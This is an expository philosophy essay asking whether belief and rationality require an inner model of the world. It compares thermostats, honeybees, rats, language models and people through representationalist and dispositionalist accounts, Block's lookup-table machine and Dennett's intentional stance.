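# Do belief and rationality require a model of the world? People, animals, minimal agents and machines

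## What it means for an agent to model its surroundings

People explain each other's actions by citing beliefs and desires. A woman walks to the fridge, for example, because she wants milk and believes there is some inside. People also talk this way about much simpler things, as when someone says that a thermostat switched the heating on because it "thinks" the room is cold. Most listeners take the first explanation literally and the second as a manner of speaking. Philosophers of mind and action disagree about what justifies the difference. A popular answer is that the woman has a model of her surroundings, whereas the thermostat only reacts to them.

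The woman cannot see the milk behind the closed door, so she relies on something she has retained from yesterday. If her son finished the carton overnight, she is wrong, and she will be surprised when she opens the door and may set off for the shop. The thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. The strip bends as the air cools, and at a certain bend it closes a circuit that starts the furnace. A candle next to the strip will keep the furnace off even in a freezing room. Part of the dispute is whether the thermostat has then made a mistake or is just in a bad spot.

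Words like "believe" and "rational" may apply to the woman because she has a model. If so, an agent without one has no beliefs and cannot be irrational either. Alternatively, the words may apply for some other reason, and a model may just be how human beings happen to have beliefs and be rational.

### Two vocabularies and a paradigm

The words at issue are either epistemic, such as "believe", "know", "evidence" and "justified", or practical, such as "want", "intend", "act for a reason" and "choose rationally". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains one difference between the two groups by what philosophers call direction of fit: a belief ought to match the world, so a person with a false belief has made a mistake, but a person with an unfulfilled desire has not. A woman who believes there is milk in the fridge is open to criticism for her belief if she saw the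 empty carton last night, and for her action if she wants the milk but heads for the garage.

In *Communication Breakdown*, Kibble finds a similar division in the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who separates epistemic rationality, which concerns knowledge, from teleological rationality, the purposeful choice of means to an end. (Habermas adds communicative rationality, the ability to defend what one says.) An agent might have either of the first two kinds without the other, so whether rationality requires a model of the world could have a different answer for each.

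People are the paradigm case for both vocabularies, meaning the case from which speakers learn the words and which any account of them has to get right. Children learn "thinks" and "wants" from parents and playmates. Most philosophers would reject a theory on which adult humans believed nothing, though a few, the eliminativists, accept one. Ludwig Wittgenstein went further and held that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see, be blind or be conscious.

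Crane (2015), in *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains*, replies that speakers routinely apply words beyond their paradigm cases. If a child who has been watching Superman asks whether people can fly, the answer is no, but in a conversation about travelling to Turin, the answer is yes. Crane sees no temptation to say that "fly" has changed its meaning between the two conversations. Speakers have extended "picture" in the same way, from portraits to films and Jackson Pollock's drip paintings.

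This shows that extending a word can be legitimate, but it gives no rule for telling which extensions are. When people extended "fly" from birds to airline passengers, they dropped the flapping and kept the movement through the air. With "believe", they disagree about what must be kept, which might be an inner state with the right content, a pattern of behaviour, or speech.

### Four senses of "model"

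Some disputes about whether a simple system has a model are about what the word "model" means. In the discussion of *without models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Richard Kennaway and a commenter agree about every part of a thermostat, but Kennaway insists that it contains no model of the room. The commenter answers that it does, because anyone who has the sensor reading can describe the room more briefly than someone without it. Kennaway eventually allows that the curve of the thermostat's bimetallic strip is a "trivial model" with one variable, but adds that this does not explain how the thermostat controls anything.

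The commenter has covariation in mind. Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* gives the usual definition, on which a state V indicates a condition T when V makes T more probable, that is, when P(T|V) > P(T). If a room is cold one hour in five, but 99 hours in 100 when the strip is bent, then the bend indicates cold. This definition is easy to satisfy. The level of the sea indicates the position of the moon, and a wedge under a door indicates that the door is open. The philosopher Fred Dretske therefore also required that the system have acquired the state because it covaries with something. That rules out the sea but not Facchin's example of a gun's firing pin, whose contact with the bullet indicates that someone has pulled the trigger. Gunmakers install the pin because of that link, but nobody supposes that a gun represents its trigger.

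Kennaway uses "model" to mean something closer to mirroring. One structure mirrors another when its parts correspond to the other's parts and the relations among them are preserved, as the order of stations on an underground map matches their order on the line. Mathematicians call such a correspondence a homomorphism. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, propose testing whether mirroring contributes to an agent's success by disrupting it and seeing whether the agent's success changes. Suppose a thermostat's bimetallic strip were altered so that its shape at 33 degrees was closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34. The order of the shapes would no longer match the order of the temperatures, but the thermostat would work as before if each shape still switched the furnace correctly. The thermostat therefore depends on covariation between shape and temperature,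 not on mirroring.

Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, discusses the philosopher William Ramsey's example of a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car steers itself along an S-shaped road. If the groove were straight, the car would leave the road.

Morgan denies that the devices differ in kind. The strip's curvature follows the order of temperatures, and even a warning light with only two states crudely mirrors whatever it responds to. A car's oil light is as much a measuring instrument as its fuel gauge, though it makes fewer distinctions. Morgan seems right that mirroring comes in degrees and that nearly every detector does a little of it. But the altered strip still shows a real difference in what each device's success depends on.

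In a further sense, a "model" is a map that an agent can consult when the thing mapped is absent. Philosophers call this offline use. For example, a person with a street map can plan next month's trip at home. The toy car cannot use its groove this way, because it has no means of finding out where the road bends by running the rudder along the groove while the car stands still.

Honeybees come close to having a model of their surroundings. A forager that returns to the hive dances to signal the direction and distance of food that is out of sight, and other bees use this information to guide their flight. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) forced bees through tunnels that took them off course. When the bees came out, they immediately turned towards where the food should have been. Their bearings were right on average but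 varied widely between individuals. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* describes experiments in which researchers trained bees to visit a feeding site, closed it for two or three days and then let the bees follow dances for a different site. Bees that had followed only a few rounds of dancing flew first to the old site.

It is unclear whether this amounts to a map. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee as foundation*, found that bumblebees store several vectors (each a direction with a distance) side by side in long-term memory, and they call the existence of a cognitive map in insects "highly contentious". *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation* suggests that the bee either links each known place to its own homeward vector or joins the places in a single map, but its experiments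 could not determine which. Even if the bee only links places to vectors, it has stored information to guide it when the food is absent.

A stored vector gives only the location of the food. A world model adds predictions of what would happen if the bee took one action rather than another. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines a world model as one that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state, written as P(s′|s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given state s and action a. The psychologist Kenneth Craik described the idea in 1943, writing that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives before acting.

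The rat is the usual animal example. Cells in its hippocampus fire when it is at particular places, and the pattern of which cells fire together matches the layout of the maze. While the rat is asleep or planning, the cells can also fire in sequences that correspond to routes it could take. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski suggest that the rat is perhaps simulating routes to pick the shortest.

Engineers use the term "world model" more loosely. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the field has no agreed definition and that some researchers apply the term to video generators that produce realistic footage without predicting the effect of any action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) proposes reserving the term for systems that keep an internal representation of a state, model how that state changes and make testable predictions. This stricter definition is the useful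 one for questions about belief and action.

"Inner model" is the broader term for any state or process inside an agent that stands for features of its surroundings and guides what it does. World models are inner models, and so are maps that guide an agent. Morgan and his opponents disagree about whether the thermostat's strip "stands for" anything.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely usual

Someone who says that belief depends on models may mean any of these:

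- A model is necessary for belief. A single genuine believer without a model would refute this.
- A model is sufficient for belief. A single system that had a model and believed nothing would refute this.
- A model is only the usual cause of the behaviour that earns the word. Anything that behaved the same way by other means would believe too.

Few philosophers think that representing the world is enough for belief, even among those whose accounts centre on inner states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also require that the agent can use the state in inference and in working out how to get what it wants. Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north points downwards, so by swimming north the bacteria reach deeper water and escape the oxygen near the surface, which is toxic to them. Dretske allowed that the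 magnets represent the direction of safe water but denied that the bacteria have full beliefs, because they lack an integrated set of such systems and do not learn by association. He regarded the exact cut-off as a matter of terminology. Some scientific simulators, by contrast, predict a great deal, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* observes that one kind selects no interventions.

The serious claim is that belief requires a model of the world, which is easy to confuse with the claim that such models are what usually cause believers to act as they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two with the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is inside him, but it seems natural to say he believes that tax returns are due in April. If a surgeon then found no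 inner representations of the right sort, anyone who thinks a model is necessary would have to deny that he believes this. Dispositionalists, who hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and think in the ways that fit it, would still say that he does.

Perhaps no such alien is possible, because nothing could behave like that without representing a good deal. A dispositionalist can accept that every creature with Rudolfo's abilities has a model and still hold that the model matters only because it produces those abilities.

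The strength of the necessity claim also depends on what "model" means. The claim is close to trivial if covariation is enough, since any system that adjusts to its surroundings needs some state that varies with them. It is a bold claim if belief requires a world model, and it then becomes doubtful whether honeybees have beliefs.

### Policies and two ways of choosing

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, or after each history of inputs. A thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 21. Everything that acts has a policy in this sense, whether or not the rule is explicitly represented inside it.

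An agent can choose its actions with or without using a model. In model-based choice, it predicts the outcome of each available action and takes the one with the best prediction. It scores each action a by adding up P(s′|s, a) × V(s′) over all possible next states, where V(s′) is how good it would be to end up in state s′. In model-free choice, the agent relies on values or habits stored from past reward. The simplest scheme keeps a number Q for each action in each situation, which summarizes how well the action has been rewarded but not why. After a reward r, the agent shifts Q by a small fraction α of the difference between r and Q: Q becomes Q + α(r − Q). With α at 0.1, an action valued at 0.5 that brings a reward of 1 rises to 0.55.

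The woman might go to the fridge because she remembers the milk and predicts that she will find it, or out of habit, because years of morning walks to the fridge have ended in milk. On most days an onlooker could not tell the difference. But on the morning after she has seen the empty carton, she will go to the shop if she is acting on a prediction and to the fridge if she is acting out of habit. Most people have done both, so even people, the standard example of agents, do not always act from a model.

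Kibble takes a hierarchy of agents from a standard textbook on artificial intelligence. The simplest is a reflex agent, which follows if-then rules that could be listed in a table. Above it is a "model-based reflex agent", which keeps track of the state of the world but need not predict anything, so "model-based" means less here than in "model-based choice". Agents that pursue goals or maximise some measure of utility rank higher still. The textbook also defines a rational agent, without mentioning models, as one that acts to maximise the expected value of a performance measure.

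### The cases and the four positions

Eight cases serve to test the criteria.

- A doorstop holds a door open, senses nothing and never changes what it does.
- A thermostat responds to one variable. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats it as an "as-if" agent, whose behaviour roughly fits a theory of rational choice, and Daniel Dennett made it a famous test of how far belief extends.
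- A lookup table stores a ready response to every possible input history and computes nothing else, which makes it the standard challenge to anyone who judges by behaviour alone.
- A bacterium steers by a magnet or by chemical traces, and it has a life to keep going.
- A honeybee flies to food it cannot currently sense and passes the location on.
- A rat learns mazes and may rehearse routes before it runs them.
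- A language model learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and now often works as an agent on long tasks.
- A person does all the things for which the words exist, including talking about her own mistakes.

There are four positions in the field. Representationalism holds that believing something means having an inner state that has that content and plays the right role. Interpretationism holds that an agent has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. In Dennett's version, the interpreter takes the intentional stance, predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A third, more demanding view holds that only creatures that have language or grasp the idea of being wrong can have beliefs. Its best-known defender is Donald Davidson, who is also an interpretationist. The fourth starts from action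 and holds that a minimal agent, such as a bacterium, can act for its own ends without an inner model.

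## The view that belief requires an inner model

In a 1929 paper partly about infinity, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician F. P. Ramsey described a belief as a "map by which we steer". He thought an infinite map would be useless because nobody could take it in, and the journey would be over before the traveller needed the remoter parts. A belief is therefore something finite that a person carries and uses to get about. The woman who wants milk relies on her belief about where to find it, and when that belief is out of date she arrives at an empty shelf.

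Representationalists take this picture close to literally. Ramsey did so only for some believers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), he counted the beliefs of animals as dispositions to act. On his view, a chicken that avoids one kind of caterpillar after bad experiences with it believes that those caterpillars are poisonous, and avoiding them is part of having that belief. He thought that people's beliefs also involve words, spoken or imagined. The chicken is a hard case for representationalists, who must either deny that it has a belief or show that it has an inner representation as well as a new habit.

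### Sentences, indicators and decoupled states

Jerry Fodor thought that people store their beliefs as sentences in an inner language that the whole species shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief compares this with a spreadsheet. When someone types 4 into cell A1, the computer stores a line of machine code that means "cell A1 contains 4". If column B doubles column A, the computer uses that line to produce another that means "cell B1 contains 8". On this view, a person similarly believes that water is H2O if she has a sentence with that meaning in her head and can use it to draw conclusions and plan.

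Philosophers often say that such a sentence is in her "belief box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend representationalism but dislike the phrase because it suggests that all beliefs sit in one place. The metaphor was meant to show that a person can take different attitudes to one sentence. For example, she can believe, hope or doubt that it will rain.

Fodor's evidence that people think in mental sentences was that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger, as one would expect if both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. But maps also have parts that can be rearranged, and some representationalists think beliefs are more like maps. If a cartographer moves a mountain north, its distance from the coast changes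 at once, whereas someone with a list of sentences has to work out each consequence separately. People do seem to revise many beliefs together without effort. They also hold beliefs that contradict each other, which is easier to do in sentences than on a single map.

Fred Dretske started from simpler states, which merely indicate something. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he asked how the meaning of an inner state could make any difference to what an animal does. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, and the word she is singing may mean something, but the glass would have broken whatever the word meant. Dretske's answer was learning, and Ramsey's chicken shows how it works:

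1. Before the chicken has tasted a caterpillar, some state of its visual system already occurs when that kind of caterpillar is in front of it. The state has no particular effect on what the chicken does.
2. The chicken eats a few and feels ill each time.
3. Its brain changes so that the state now makes it back away.

The change affected this state, rather than the one that occurs when the chicken is in front of grain, because this state occurs when caterpillars are present. So the fact that it indicates caterpillars helps explain why it now moves the chicken's legs. The magnets in Dretske's bacteria steer them without any learning.

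Kim Sterelny thought that a state like the chicken's could still be too close to a reflex to count as belief. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) he tied belief to "decoupled" representations, which track some feature of the world but have no particular response attached. The chicken's visual state only makes it back away. It would be decoupled if the chicken could also use it to keep its chicks away from the caterpillars, or to find a caterpillar when it wanted one. A honeybee's representation of where food is is slightly decoupled, because the bee uses it both to fly there and to direct its dance.

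### Beliefs as causes

A woman goes to the fridge because she believes there is milk in it. Beliefs also have effects that nobody chooses. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that believing one is getting nicotine affects cravings more than actually getting it. The representationalist argues that if beliefs have effects, they must be states that are already in the believer and cause those effects. On this view, a pattern of behaviour cannot be the cause, because it includes the behaviour being explained.

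Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that anyone who says believing is just being disposed to act must also say what in the person produces the action. They compare this to a pane of glass, which breaks because of a blow and the way the glass is built, not because of its fragility. The cause of the action might be a kind of brain state, but no single kind seems to go with a given belief. The cause would then be a huge list of unrelated brain states, and it would be a mystery how anyone predicts behaviour from such a list. If the cause is instead psychological, mental representations are the obvious candidate, and the dispositionalist has conceded the argument.

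They add an old experiment on sorting playing cards. People told to make a pile of the spades and clubs are faster and more accurate than people told to make a pile of the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although both groups are picking out the same cards. On a representationalist account, the second group has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before acting. A dispositionalist who says that one group is disposed to sort fast and the other slowly is only restating the result.

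In *Superficialism About Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel, the best-known living dispositionalist, answers by comparing beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is just to be disposed to act and feel in certain ways, such as talking to strangers. Psychologists may one day find out how an extravert's brain produces these dispositions, but a creature with a quite different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that traits do not explain behaviour the way beliefs do. Knowing that Barack Obama is conscientious helps us predict that he pays his debts, but his conscientiousness is not a part of him that interacts with other parts to make him pay.

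Both sides can agree that something inside the woman sends her to the fridge. They disagree about whether "belief" refers to that inner cause, as "gold" refers to whatever has the right atoms, or to the pattern it produces, as "extravert" does. The argument from causes does not settle this on its own. But it raises a problem for anyone who, like Schwitzgebel, holds both that beliefs are patterns and that they serve as premises from which people draw conclusions, since drawing a conclusion looks like one state causing another.

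### False beliefs

When the woman finds the shelf empty, she turns out to have been wrong. Something about her must have had the false content that there was milk in the fridge, because neither her walk nor her desire for milk can be false. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that representations can be true or false, whereas it is unclear what it would mean for a disposition to be false.

But covariation alone does not give representationalists this advantage. If an inner state only makes it more probable that there is milk, then its occurring when there is no milk is unlikely but is not a misrepresentation. Dretske therefore appealed to function. A state that has acquired the function of indicating caterpillars is in error when it occurs in front of a twig. Even then, whether a state misrepresents can be disputed. If someone ships the magnetic bacteria to the southern hemisphere, where magnetic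 north points upwards, they swim into oxygen that harms them. One can say that their magnets misrepresent where the safe water is, or that the magnets correctly indicate magnetic north and the bacteria are in the wrong hemisphere. The thermostat with a candle beside it raised the same difficulty.

Ramsey also gave an account of falsity that does not require inner content. In "Facts and Propositions" (1927) he suggested that the chicken's avoidance counts as the belief that the caterpillars are poisonous because avoiding them is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. The belief is false if they are harmless. This works for the chicken because everyone knows it is trying not to get ill. The account is harder to apply to the woman, because her walk to the fridge is useful if there is milk in it and she wants milk, but also if there is beer in it and she wants beer. Her behaviour therefore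 shows what she believes only to someone who already knows what she wants.

### One belief with many desires

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach made this dependence on desire the standard objection to behaviourism, which is that no list of actions corresponds to a belief by itself. A person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella, unless she likes getting wet or thinks the umbrella leaks. Similarly, a person who wants an ice-cream cone takes the one in front of her, unless she thinks it is a joke cone filled with axle grease.

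Representationalists take this as evidence of how the agent works inside. Suppose an animal can be in any of 20 states of information and any of 20 states of desire. It could have a separate reflex for each of the 400 combinations, or it could have 40 states and a general way of combining one of each kind. If a new fact changes the animal's information, the second design adjusts its behaviour for all 20 desires at once, while the first needs 20 new reflexes. People are plainly more like the second. The woman who learns that the milk has gone will change what she does, whether she wanted it for tea, a cake or the cat.

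The argument works against the claim that a belief is a reflex, and against any attempt to define beliefs purely by outward movements. It doesn't refute Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism, because he freely mentions other mental states when he describes what a believer is disposed to do. The arithmetic shows only that 400 reflexes would be wasteful. A creature that somehow had them all would behave just like the other creature, so the representationalist needs a reason to say that it has no beliefs.

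### Block's machine

Ned Block (1981) described a creature of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block argued against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a questioner types. He used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.

Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Imagine that a very large team lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records the list on tape. The questioner types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of those. It continues this way for an hour and never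 says anything foolish. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and adds in a note that it has no mental states, which rules out beliefs.

Block's point also applies beyond typed conversation. Suppose Martians had eyes that worked like film cameras, passing on pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call them stupid for that. But only a limited number of such pictures can occur in a lifetime, so in principle a team could list every possible course of experience and store a suitable movement for each. The resulting robot would act like a person in every situation, but its only internal process would be looking up stored movements.

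Nobody could build either device. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, so the number of possible conversations is (10^15)^100, or 10^1500. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Block replies that this does not matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. A definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong even if paper clips were possible but did not exist. Block also thinks the one-hour limit does not matter, since people have a limit too, and none could keep up a conversation for 500 years.

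Those who base their account of belief on behaviour have replied in several ways. In 1978 Daniel Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's paper, proposed that a system is intelligent if it gives sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block's rejoinder is that this gives up the original position, because it adds a condition on what happens inside. That seems correct, although the condition is very weak and does not mention models. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the character of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. A defender of the behavioural account can also accept the consequence. Schwitzgebel notes that a strict behaviourist must say that a figure of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted and reacted like someone who had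 them.

Schwitzgebel's own position avoids this because he also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise. If Block's machine feels nothing when a conversation takes an unexpected turn, it is at best a borderline believer. This explains the intuition about the machine without supporting representationalism, because it doesn't depend on how the machine represents anything.

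Block claims less than representationalists need. Block describes Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but process information quite differently, and thinks it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent. The machine example shows that some ways of producing behaviour rule out thought, but not which ways produce thought. Block says only that the processing must have a certain "richness". Block also imagines a robot that computes the path of every particle in your body and then moves as you would. Block doubts that the robot thinks, although it contains an exact model of a thinker, and this counts against the idea that an accurate model would be enough.

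### Beliefs that nobody has stored

Dennett pointed out in 1978 that his readers already believed that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, though they had probably never thought about it. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. She cannot have stored a sentence for each. Ramsey's remark about infinite maps applies here, because if a belief is something a person carries, she can carry only a finite number.

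Representationalists usually reply that she has stored one belief, which they call explicit, and can quickly derive the others, which they call implicit. This preserves the ordinary way of talking, but it creates two problems. "Quickly" has no sharp boundary, so there is no fact about where her beliefs stop. The more serious problem is that an implicit belief becomes a readiness to reach a conclusion when the question comes up, which is what dispositionalists say belief is in general.

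A map does better with the planets, because a diagram of the solar system shows all these facts at once. It does less well with the zebras, because a map of the savannah leaves out many things that are there, so leaving out overcoats does not represent the zebras as having none.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold a stricter view, on which a person literally believes only what she has stored as a representation. Readers therefore had no belief about whether zebras wear overcoats until Dennett brought it up. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments can show which beliefs a person has stored, because retrieving something generally takes less time than inferring it. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should agree with it faster than with the claim that there are fewer than 127, which she has to infer. They admit that the test is imperfect, because someone may take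 longer to recall an old password she has stored than to work out that the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents named Bush. They also admit that their theory will often conflict with what people ordinarily say about beliefs, and when it does, they favor the theory.

Neither reply covers another of Dennett's examples. A programmer said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The program nearly always did this, and an opponent could exploit the habit. But the code contained no such rule, and nobody could quickly derive one from it. The habit emerged from many other instructions working together. Few philosophers would say that the program literally had a belief. But a human player might have the same habit for the same sort of reason, and her coach would naturally say that she thinks the queen should come out early.

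In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor responded by separating the rules by which a mind works from the thoughts it works on. The mind need not represent the rules, but it must represent the particular thoughts that lead to each move, such as that the bishop is under attack. The player would then have stored beliefs about bishops, and "she thinks the queen should come out early" would be loose talk about their joint effect. This is consistent and may even describe the player correctly. But the coach can use the remark to predict her next game, and someone who accepts such remarks as literally true has abandoned the requirement that every belief have its own representation.

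### What stored beliefs explain

The positive argument for stored beliefs is that they explain behaviour that looks odd from outside. Schwitzgebel describes a man who reads an email saying that a bridge will be closed, drives towards it anyway, and remembers the email only when the bridge comes into view. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the man believed, on the way, that the bridge was closed, because he had some of the relevant dispositions and lacked others. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that he had stored the belief but failed to retrieve it, which at least explains why he drove towards the bridge.

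Some theorists think people keep beliefs in separate stores that may contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used these beliefs on different occasions and so did not notice the conflict.

Their other evidence is how people react when they do notice a conflict. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend a long time turning knobs, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the task was fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger argued that $20 was enough reason to lie, while people who had lied for $1 had to think badly of themselves or decide that the task had not been so dull. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs are states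 that change according to their own laws, which psychologists can discover but ordinary speakers would not guess.

Schwitzgebel accepts research of this kind but denies that it reveals what belief is, because its subjects are human and a creature from elsewhere might obey different laws. He imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who both find plaid dungarees hideous. They say so, feel revolted by them and would never wear them. It then turns out that Jordan's mind has a different architecture, so that strictly speaking he does not believe the dungarees are hideous but only "schmelieves" it. People would want a word for what the friends have in common, and Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" already is that word. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* he adds that representationalists cannot easily say which stored representation governs a given action. The woman may have gone to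 the fridge because she had stored "there is milk in the fridge", "there is milk on the top shelf" or "we have milk".

Schwitzgebel seems right about everyday speech, where people say what Jordan believes without knowing how his mind is built. The psychological evidence gives good reason to think that human beings store representations and act on them. But it would follow that belief requires representations only if "belief", like "gold", names whatever underlying structure its familiar examples share, and experiments on human beings cannot show that it does.

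### The kind of model the view needs

Covariation, one of the four senses of "model", is too weak for the representationalist. Block's machine has it, since its position on the tape varies with what the questioner has typed. Mirroring is more than the view requires, except for those who think that beliefs are literally like maps. The English sentence "the river bends twice" describes a river without resembling it, and a sentence in Fodor's inner language need not resemble what it is about either.

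The arguments mostly require an inner state that can be used offline. The woman needs something that stands for the milk while the fridge door is closed, that can be wrong, and that she can use whether she wants tea or a cake. Sterelny's decoupled states come closest to this description. Dretske's learned indicators do not quite fit it, because the chicken's visual state may occur only when the chicken is looking at something.

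On this view, an agent also needs a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. On Fodor's account, a stored sentence counts as a belief only if the agent can use it to work out how to get what it wants, and for that the agent needs some idea of what its actions would lead to. The woman's belief about the milk would not lead her to the fridge unless she also expected that walking there and opening the door would put the milk within reach. Most beliefs are not themselves predictions of this kind, and a person can believe that garden snails are hermaphrodites without ever acting on it.

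## The view that belief is whatever makes an agent predictable as rational

If a belief is something stored in the head, a good enough brain scan could show whether the woman believes there is milk in the fridge, even if she refused to say. Dennett (1981) discusses almost the same example in *True Believers*. He says that on this view, asking whether she has the belief is like asking whether she has caught a virus. On the opposite view, it is more like asking whether she has style, and the answer depends partly on the asker's interests. Dennett drew on both views, holding that belief is perfectly objective but that an observer can detect it only by trying a particular method of prediction and seeing how well it works.

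Dennett calls this method the intentional stance, and an "intentional system" is anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in quantity. (Philosophers use "intentional" here to mean "about something", not "deliberate".) If horoscopes really predicted some people's lives, Dennett says, we could call those people astrological systems and would want to know why horoscopes worked on them. There seem to be no such people, but the intentional stance does predict the behaviour of nearly everyone. He claims that being a believer is nothing more than being an intentional system.

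### Three ways to predict

From the physical stance, a person predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, a person ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, it may no longer work as designed, and a person can then predict what it will do only from the physical stance.

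The intentional stance ignores the design as well. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced it with a chess computer whose program had become too complicated even for its designers to follow. Its opponent's best hope was to ask which move would be most rational, given the rules and the aim of winning, and to expect that one. The general procedure has four steps:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
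2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been exposed to.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires in the light of those beliefs.

For the second step, Dennett's rule is to credit the system with every truth that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests. A man who watched someone load a gun would struggle to persuade a court that he didn't know it was loaded. But Dennett doesn't know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in the room he is in, because it doesn't matter to him.

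False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually includes true beliefs. The woman wrongly believes there is milk in the fridge because she rightly believes there was some yesterday. Dennett guesses that the rule for true beliefs covers more than 90% of what anyone believes.

The observer starts by attributing basic desires to the system, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then adds desires for whatever the system thinks will lead to these. An observer could not work out from that list that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy, and can attribute that desire only because the diner has ordered the meal. Dennett thinks that having to put desires and beliefs into words makes them more exact than they would otherwise be. In his view, this is why it can seem obvious that beliefs are like sentences stored in the head.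 If he is right, Fodor modelled all beliefs on a special case, the belief that someone has just put into words.

### The lectern and the Martians

The stance also works, up to a point, on clams, apple trees and lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. The stance even seems to work on a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, so we can correctly predict that the lectern will not move.

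Dennett rejects this case because the stance predicts nothing new about the lectern. We already knew that it would stay where it was, and we chose its belief and desire to fit, as we could for a doorstop. With a person or a chess computer, the stance lets us make predictions that we could not in practice make any other way. Attempts to state the stance mathematically also face the problem of desires chosen to fit the behaviour.

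But this seems to make belief a product of the observer's ignorance. An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without taking the intentional stance. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to her. They calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street and know days ahead where the Dow Jones will close, without thinking of anyone as wanting to sell. If something is a believer only for observers who need the stance to predict it, we are believers for each other but not for the Martians.

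Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. But they do not see that the effect on the market would have been the same if he had placed the order in any of countless other ways, or if another broker had placed it. Someone who did not know that an engine can take different spark plugs would have a similar gap in his understanding, however well he could predict the engine's movements.

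In a second version, a Martian and a human compete at prediction. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She says that her caller is coming home early with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles off. He cannot understand how the human did it with so little information. Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, since a Martian who competes with a human is already treating that human as someone with beliefs. He concludes from this that the Martians must at least have the concept of belief, because they need it for each other.

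They have missed a pattern, which Dennett (1991) explains in *Real Patterns* using a grid of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. But if the dots form five black squares, apart from a few strays, it is shorter to state the rule and list the exceptions. Picking out one dot from 900 takes about ten bits, so nine strays add only about 90 bits. If half the dots are wrong, the rule saves nothing, and there is no longer a pattern. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

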